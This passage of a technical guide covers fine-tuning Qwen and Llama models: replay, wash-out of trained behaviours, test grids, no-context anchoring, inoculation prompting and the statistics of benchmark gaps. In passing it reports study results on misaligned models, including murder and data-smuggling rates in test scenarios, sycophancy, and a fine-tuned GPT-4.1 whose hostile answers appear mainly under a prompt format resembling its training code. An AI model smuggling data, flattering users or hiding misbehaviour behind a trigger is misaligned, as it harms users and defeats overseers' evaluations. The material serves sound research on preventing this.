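Early replay also helped when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. GPQA rose from 50.5% without replay to 65.2% with it, while misbehaviour rose only from 1.3% to 4.8%. When they added replay and also left out the 5% most surprising tokens in Opus's responses, GPQA was 65.7% and misbehaviour 14%, both worse than with replay alone.

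Late replay erodes the target behaviour because the model has already learned it by then, and nothing in the new data reinforces it.

Yet late repair worked well in the final row of the Thinking Machines table. After training the model on the company's documents, the researchers used on-policy distillation on Tulu 3 prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. IFEval rose from 79% to 83%, and knowledge of the documents rose from 36% to 41%. This repair used a different method and had to preserve something different, knowledge of the documents. The Tulu 3 prompts didn't ask about those documents, so the teacher's lack of knowledge about them did no harm.

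Late repair is harder for a prompt such as "Answer in one short sentence", because the prompt affects replies to nearly every question. A developer who has to do this repair should train only on inputs where long answers are still wanted, plus some of the brief target examples.

Target data can also be added during pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models forget less during fine-tuning if a small share of their pretraining data, such as 2%, came from the target domain. They start closer to the goal, so fine-tuning has to change them less. Only developers who pretrain their own models can do this.

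### Wash-out

Even a well-trained behaviour can disappear during later, unrelated training. Li and colleagues released two versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned the impermanence philosophy. One was trained only on Opus's responses. The other first went through midtraining (a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning) on synthetic documents about the specification. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on Qwen's own answers to generic instructions.

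Both versions regained GPQA accuracy and lost some of the target behaviour. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the effect, and the midtrained version 39%. As a hypothetical example, suppose training lowers a model's misbehaviour rate from 45% to 10%. Losing 88% of that 35-point improvement would bring the rate back to about 41%, and losing 39% would bring it to about 24%.

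Each curve comes from a single training run, so the gap might be smaller or larger in another. Midtraining probably made the behaviour more durable, since the difference is so big. Before the extra training, though, the midtrained version had a higher murder rate than the other (8.7% compared with 4.7%), even though it never smuggled out data and the other did so 20% of the time.

Other tests in the same paper give weaker hints about what makes a behaviour last:

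- Behaviours that the researchers trained in with LoRA and with full fine-tuning survived later training about equally well.
- Continuing to train the same LoRA weights eroded the behaviour more than merging them into the model and training a fresh set.
- Mixing on-model examples into the original training made the behaviour more durable, and the choice of prompts for those examples affected how durable.

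After a developer trains a model to resist the instruction "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes", a later update, perhaps to improve its coding, could bring the sycophancy back. Replay, which protects old abilities, could also protect this resistance. The developer would keep the examples that trained the resistance and mix some of them into the coding data from the start.

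## Checking what changed and what was lost

A developer who has internalised "Answer in one short sentence" will naturally test the trained model by asking it a few questions without the prompt. This shows whether the target behaviour is there, but it can't show damage elsewhere. For that, the developer needs a grid of tests that crosses three system prompts (none, the original one and an unrelated one) with four measurements:

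- Brevity is the share of replies to everyday questions that are one short sentence.
- Instruction following is the share of replies that do what the user's message asks, such as writing three paragraphs. With the prompt "Reply in French", the reply must also be in French.
- Knowledge is the score on MMLU.
- Reasoning is the score on MATH-500.

Each cell needs scores from both the original model and the trained one. The percentages below are invented, with the original model's score first.

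| System prompt | Brevity | Instruction following | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 → 92 | 86 → 63 | 75 → 74 | 90 → 46 |
| "Answer in one short sentence" | 94 → 95 | 65 → 62 | 74 → 74 | 60 → 45 |
| "Reply in French" | 5 → 88 | 84 → 31 | 73 → 72 | 88 → 44 |

The training worked, since the model is now brief 92% of the time without the prompt, but the grid also shows three failures.

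The first is general brevity. After training, instruction following without a system prompt fell from 86% to 63%, because users who asked for three paragraphs got one sentence. The original model scored 65% with the brevity prompt, so nearly all of the fall comes from the prompt's own effect, which training copied. The developer needs training examples in which users ask for long replies and get them.

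The trained model also disobeys other prompts. With "Reply in French", instruction following fell by 53 points. Brevity accounted for a 23-point drop in the top row, so it probably accounts for about as many points here, and most of the other 30 must come from replies in English. Positive examples with a variety of system prompts should help.

Finally, the model has lost reasoning ability. Its MATH-500 score without a prompt fell by 44 points. The brevity prompt alone lowered the original model's score by 30 points, so training added about 14 points to that drop. Knowledge scores hardly changed in any row, so a developer who ran only MMLU would have missed all three failures.

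When the developer wants to overwrite a prompt, the target behaviour should change mainly in the middle row. For example, after training against "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes", the model should agree with fewer wrong answers under that prompt, but it should still agree with as many right answers as before in all three rows.

A loss can still fall outside these four columns. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides tests into what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. In that paper, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% on IFEval, but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages. A developer whose users write in Welsh should add a column for tests in Welsh.

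Averaging the benchmark scores would hide much of the damage. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and training data tested in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning lowered the score on at least one unrelated benchmark. One Qwen model's GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. Improvements outnumbered losses 55 to 30, so the average score barely reflected such collapses.

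### When the prompt comes back

The middle row matters even if the developer plans to delete the prompt, because an operator may leave it in place or write a similar one.

On-policy distillation never trains the student with the prompt present. Wang and colleagues ran it in 14 setups, then tested the student with and without the prompt. Eight setups used system prompts for the medical and safety tasks from Ye's experiments, four used hints for simple games, and two used general advice on solving mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues also measured "harm", the share of answers that were correct without the prompt but became wrong with it. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage accuracy without the prompt, then with it. FrozenLake is a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes.

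| Setup | Original model | After distillation | Harm | With the remedy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 60.0 / 73.2 | 74.8 / 65.3 | 15.7 | 74.7 / 75.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 65.8 / 79.2 | 77.1 / 75.0 | 10.8 | 78.0 / 77.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 5.5 / 43.0 | 51.8 / 40.6 | 22.1 | 51.3 / 50.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 0.0 / 10.9 | 73.4 / 86.5 | 5.6 | 74.5 / 70.1 | 13.3 |

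Before training, the medical prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 13 points. After training, the same prompt lowered it by 9.5.

The remedy, called no-context anchoring, adds a term to the loss. If $q_x$ stands for the student's probabilities without the prompt and $q_{x,c}$ for its probabilities with it, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{distillation}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_x \,\|\, q_{x,c})$$

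The training program treats $q_x$ as fixed in the second term, so the term pulls the prompted behaviour towards the unprompted behaviour and not the reverse. The term reuses responses the student has already generated and needs one extra pass through the model per training step. Most of the 14 setups used $\beta = 0.5$. The term reduced harm in 12 of them, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points.

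Training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt worked less well in the one setup where Wang's group tried it. Accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training, then slowly recovered. A teacher may have several good ways to answer, such as opening with "Ice" or with "Because", and the student can learn one with the prompt and another without it. The student's answers with and without the prompt are then each fairly close to the teacher's but far from each other.

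Anchoring hurts performance when the student hasn't fully internalised the prompt. In FrozenLake, the prompt still added 13 points after distillation, and anchoring removed that benefit and lowered prompted accuracy by 16 points. A developer should therefore compare the top two rows of the grid first, and use anchoring only if the prompt no longer helps.

The harm figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Qwen3-8B's medical prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", yet restoring it turned 3.7% of the correct answers wrong. Almost any change to the input will flip a few answers, and Wang's group gives no harm rates for the original models for comparison. The large falls in accuracy are harder to dismiss, although each comes from a single training run. Some of the prompts asked for concise answers or brief explanations, but none limited the reply to a single sentence, so it is unclear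 whether a model that has internalised "Answer in one short sentence" would shorten its answer about ice to "Density." when given the prompt.

### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

A model can tie a new behaviour to anything that stays constant in its training data. Suppose every training example of a brief reply has the system prompt "You are Ada, the bank's assistant". The model may learn to be brief only with that prompt. A developer who then tests it with "You are a helpful assistant" sees long replies and wrongly concludes that the training failed. The same mistake is more dangerous with an unwanted behaviour, because the developer concludes that it has gone when it still appears with the Ada prompt.

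Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to everyday questions at most about 2% of the time. The rate was 43% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training code.

Removing any fixed prompt could make a behaviour look weaker, which matters for the evidence on inoculation prompting because the method adds a prompt during training and removes it for testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, checked this by training models with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", in seven setups, most of them from the original inoculation experiments.

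In five of the seven setups, at least one irrelevant prompt noticeably suppressed a trait that the data taught. In the setup with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits instead, and the results from a coding setup were inconclusive. Training with one neutral prompt and testing with another was sometimes enough to lower measured misalignment.

Fixed inoculation prompts also suppressed traits the researchers wanted to keep. When the data taught a model to be both French-speaking and playful, an inoculation prompt against playfulness suppressed the French too. Using thousands of rewordings of the prompt restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. In most of the other setups, though, rewording also restored much of the unwanted trait.

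Training with an irrelevant prompt helps estimate how much of an effect comes from the change of prompt alone. Suppose a model shows an unwanted trait in 60% of its replies after ordinary training, 35% after training with an irrelevant prompt and 20% after training with an inoculation prompt. The change of prompt then accounts for 25 points of the 40-point drop, and the meaning of the inoculation prompt accounts for the other 15.

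Riché and Warncke couldn't give a general estimate of that share, and they ran each condition only once. They still think that inoculation has an effect of its own, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides supporting evidence. In its experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters, prompts that asked for the bad behaviour reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the model had merely tied the behaviour to the prompt, the behaviour should have fully returned when the prompt was restored.

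Each row of the grid therefore needs several wordings. A developer who has overwritten "Agree with whatever answer the user proposes" should test that exact sentence, close paraphrases, and looser ones such as "Always side with the customer". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts which brought back more of a suppressed behaviour produced internal activations closer to those of the training prompt. A developer could therefore look for the riskiest wordings by ranking candidate prompts by that similarity and testing the closest first.

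The test for the "no prompt" row should use the same format that users' requests will have. Some models receive a default system prompt when the operator supplies none, and a chat format may mark where the system prompt begins and ends even when that prompt is empty. Riché and Warncke warn that a model can tie behaviour to those markers alone.

### How large a difference has to be

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

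$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200}$, or 2.8 points. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and at a score of 60% the standard error is 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's true ability on GPQA could be anywhere from 53% to 67%.

Comparing two models adds the noise of both. If the developer compares only the total scores, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points in the first case and 5 in the second, so a gap has to reach 8 or 10 points before it is unlikely to be chance. A reported difference of 2 points on such a test is four questions, which by itself is not evidence of harm or safety. The 3 points that Qwen3-8B lost on GPQA Diamond after CRISP's brevity training may also be chance. The falls of roughly 10 points that de la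 Fuente and Conmy saw after training on GPT-4.1's rewrites are harder to attribute to chance, particularly since they appeared with two different target behaviours.

Pairing the answers makes a test much more sensitive. Both models answer the same questions, and the developer counts the ones on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the share that only the original model gets right and $c$ the share that only the trained model gets right. The fall in the score is $b - c$, with a standard error of

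$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the original model solves 160 of 200 problems. The trained model fails 12 of those and solves 2 new ones, so its score falls from 80% to 75%. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, which makes the 5-point fall look like noise. But the paired standard error is only 1.8 points, and the fall is 2.7 times that. If the models had disagreed on 50 problems instead of 14, the same fall would have been unconvincing even with the paired standard error.

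Sampling several answers to each question helps too, because a language model often answers the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example of a paired test with 198 questions. Under plausible assumptions about the questions' difficulty, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. For HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that pairing and averaging over several answers together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the error.

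A developer can check the whole procedure by running the original model twice and comparing the results. If the two runs appear to differ, the procedure has a fault. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this as a null test, along with models known to have changed. Paraphrases of one question also shouldn't count as separate questions, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others.

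None of this accounts for the randomness of training. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models because the examples come in a different order. In Dubiński's experiments with the Hitler persona, some of the models trained on the same data never gave Hitler's name under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others gave it up to 90% of the time. Someone who trained only one model could have concluded that the prompt never brings out the name or that it often does. Three to five runs with different random seeds show whether an effect comes from the method or from chance in a single run. More seeds can't make up for too few test questions, though, because every model is tested on the same ones.

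When a grid has 12 independent cells, each tested at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the questions. A simpler precaution is to retest any suspicious cell on new questions before acting on the result.

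### Diagnosing a drop

Once a drop looks real, the developer has to find out what kind it is. Three checks, in order of cost, narrow it down:

1. Read the replies, and compare their length and format with the original model's.
2. Sample many replies to each problem from both models.
3. Briefly train a copy of the damaged model on the original model's ordinary replies, then test it again.

Formatting problems often explain much of a drop in scores. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined answers that went from right to wrong after fine-tuning, across seven pairs of models and three coding tests. In 47% of cases, the testing program couldn't run the code because of its format, such as extra tags around it. The rest were real mistakes. After Shi and colleagues trained models on short factual answers, the share of replies without a readable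 answer rose from 6% to 45% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Reply length is just as informative. In *InstructReplay*, the trained model failed fewer than 20% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly when its replies stayed within 25% of the original's length. It failed far more often when its replies were much shorter or much longer. For the short replies, IFEval scores fell by 11 points on instructions about length and by 55 or more on instructions about structure or required content.

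Overlong replies can lower scores too. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model hit the length limit in 25% of its test replies, usually because it never finished reasoning. A later round of training halved that share, and the model's MMLU score rose by 16 points.

Scoring errors and prompt formats can both distort the measured effect of fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scoring program that took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer, even when the model had already stated its choice and gone on to explain why the others were wrong. This penalised long replies and gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. A developer testing for brevity should be especially wary of such a program, because it would make a terse model look more capable than it is. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does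 Not* (2026), fine-tuning appeared to lower scores by 3.1 points in one fixed prompt format, but by only 1.6 when each model used the format that suited it best.

If the replies are short and contain no working, the developer should next ask for it with a system prompt such as "Solve the problem step by step, at any length". If this restores most of the score, the model can still reason but is brief by default. Repeated sampling without such a prompt would be misleading, since all 64 replies might be one sentence long.

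If the model does show its working and still fails, sampling many answers to each problem can show whether correct solutions have become rare or disappeared. The problems should require free-form answers. With four multiple-choice options, a model guessing at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so almost any model would seem to have kept its ability.

The third check repeats the recovery experiments, in which a few generic chat replies restored most of the lost mathematical ability. The recovery data should contain no mathematics, and the developer should give the original model the same training as a control. If only the damaged model improves, the training has uncovered an existing ability rather than taught a new one. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that a model similarly recovered its mathematical ability after training on format alone.

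Palit and colleagues distinguish a loss of access, which affects all old facts together, from a slower erosion that differs from fact to fact. So if brief training restores performance on nearly every type of problem but a scattered few don't recover, both have probably occurred.

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work, but the scorer can't read the answer | A scoring error or a changed format | Correct the scorer and rescore both models, or add positive examples in the required format |
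| Short replies, with a normal score when the prompt asks for steps | General brevity | Add hard problems with full solutions to the positive examples |
| Full solutions, and a gap that closes with many samples | The model uses the ability less often | Retrain from the original model with its own replies mixed in |
| A gap that closes only after recovery training | Strong suppression | The same, with more replay and a lower learning rate |
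| A gap that survives every check | The model has probably lost the ability, at least in part | Return to the original model, train more gently, and include the lost ability in the replay data |

The developer should run the recovery training on a copy of the model because this training can remove the target behaviour. If the repaired copy passes the whole grid, including the brevity column, the developer can keep it. Otherwise the copy is useful only for diagnosis, and the developer has to include the repair in the next training run.
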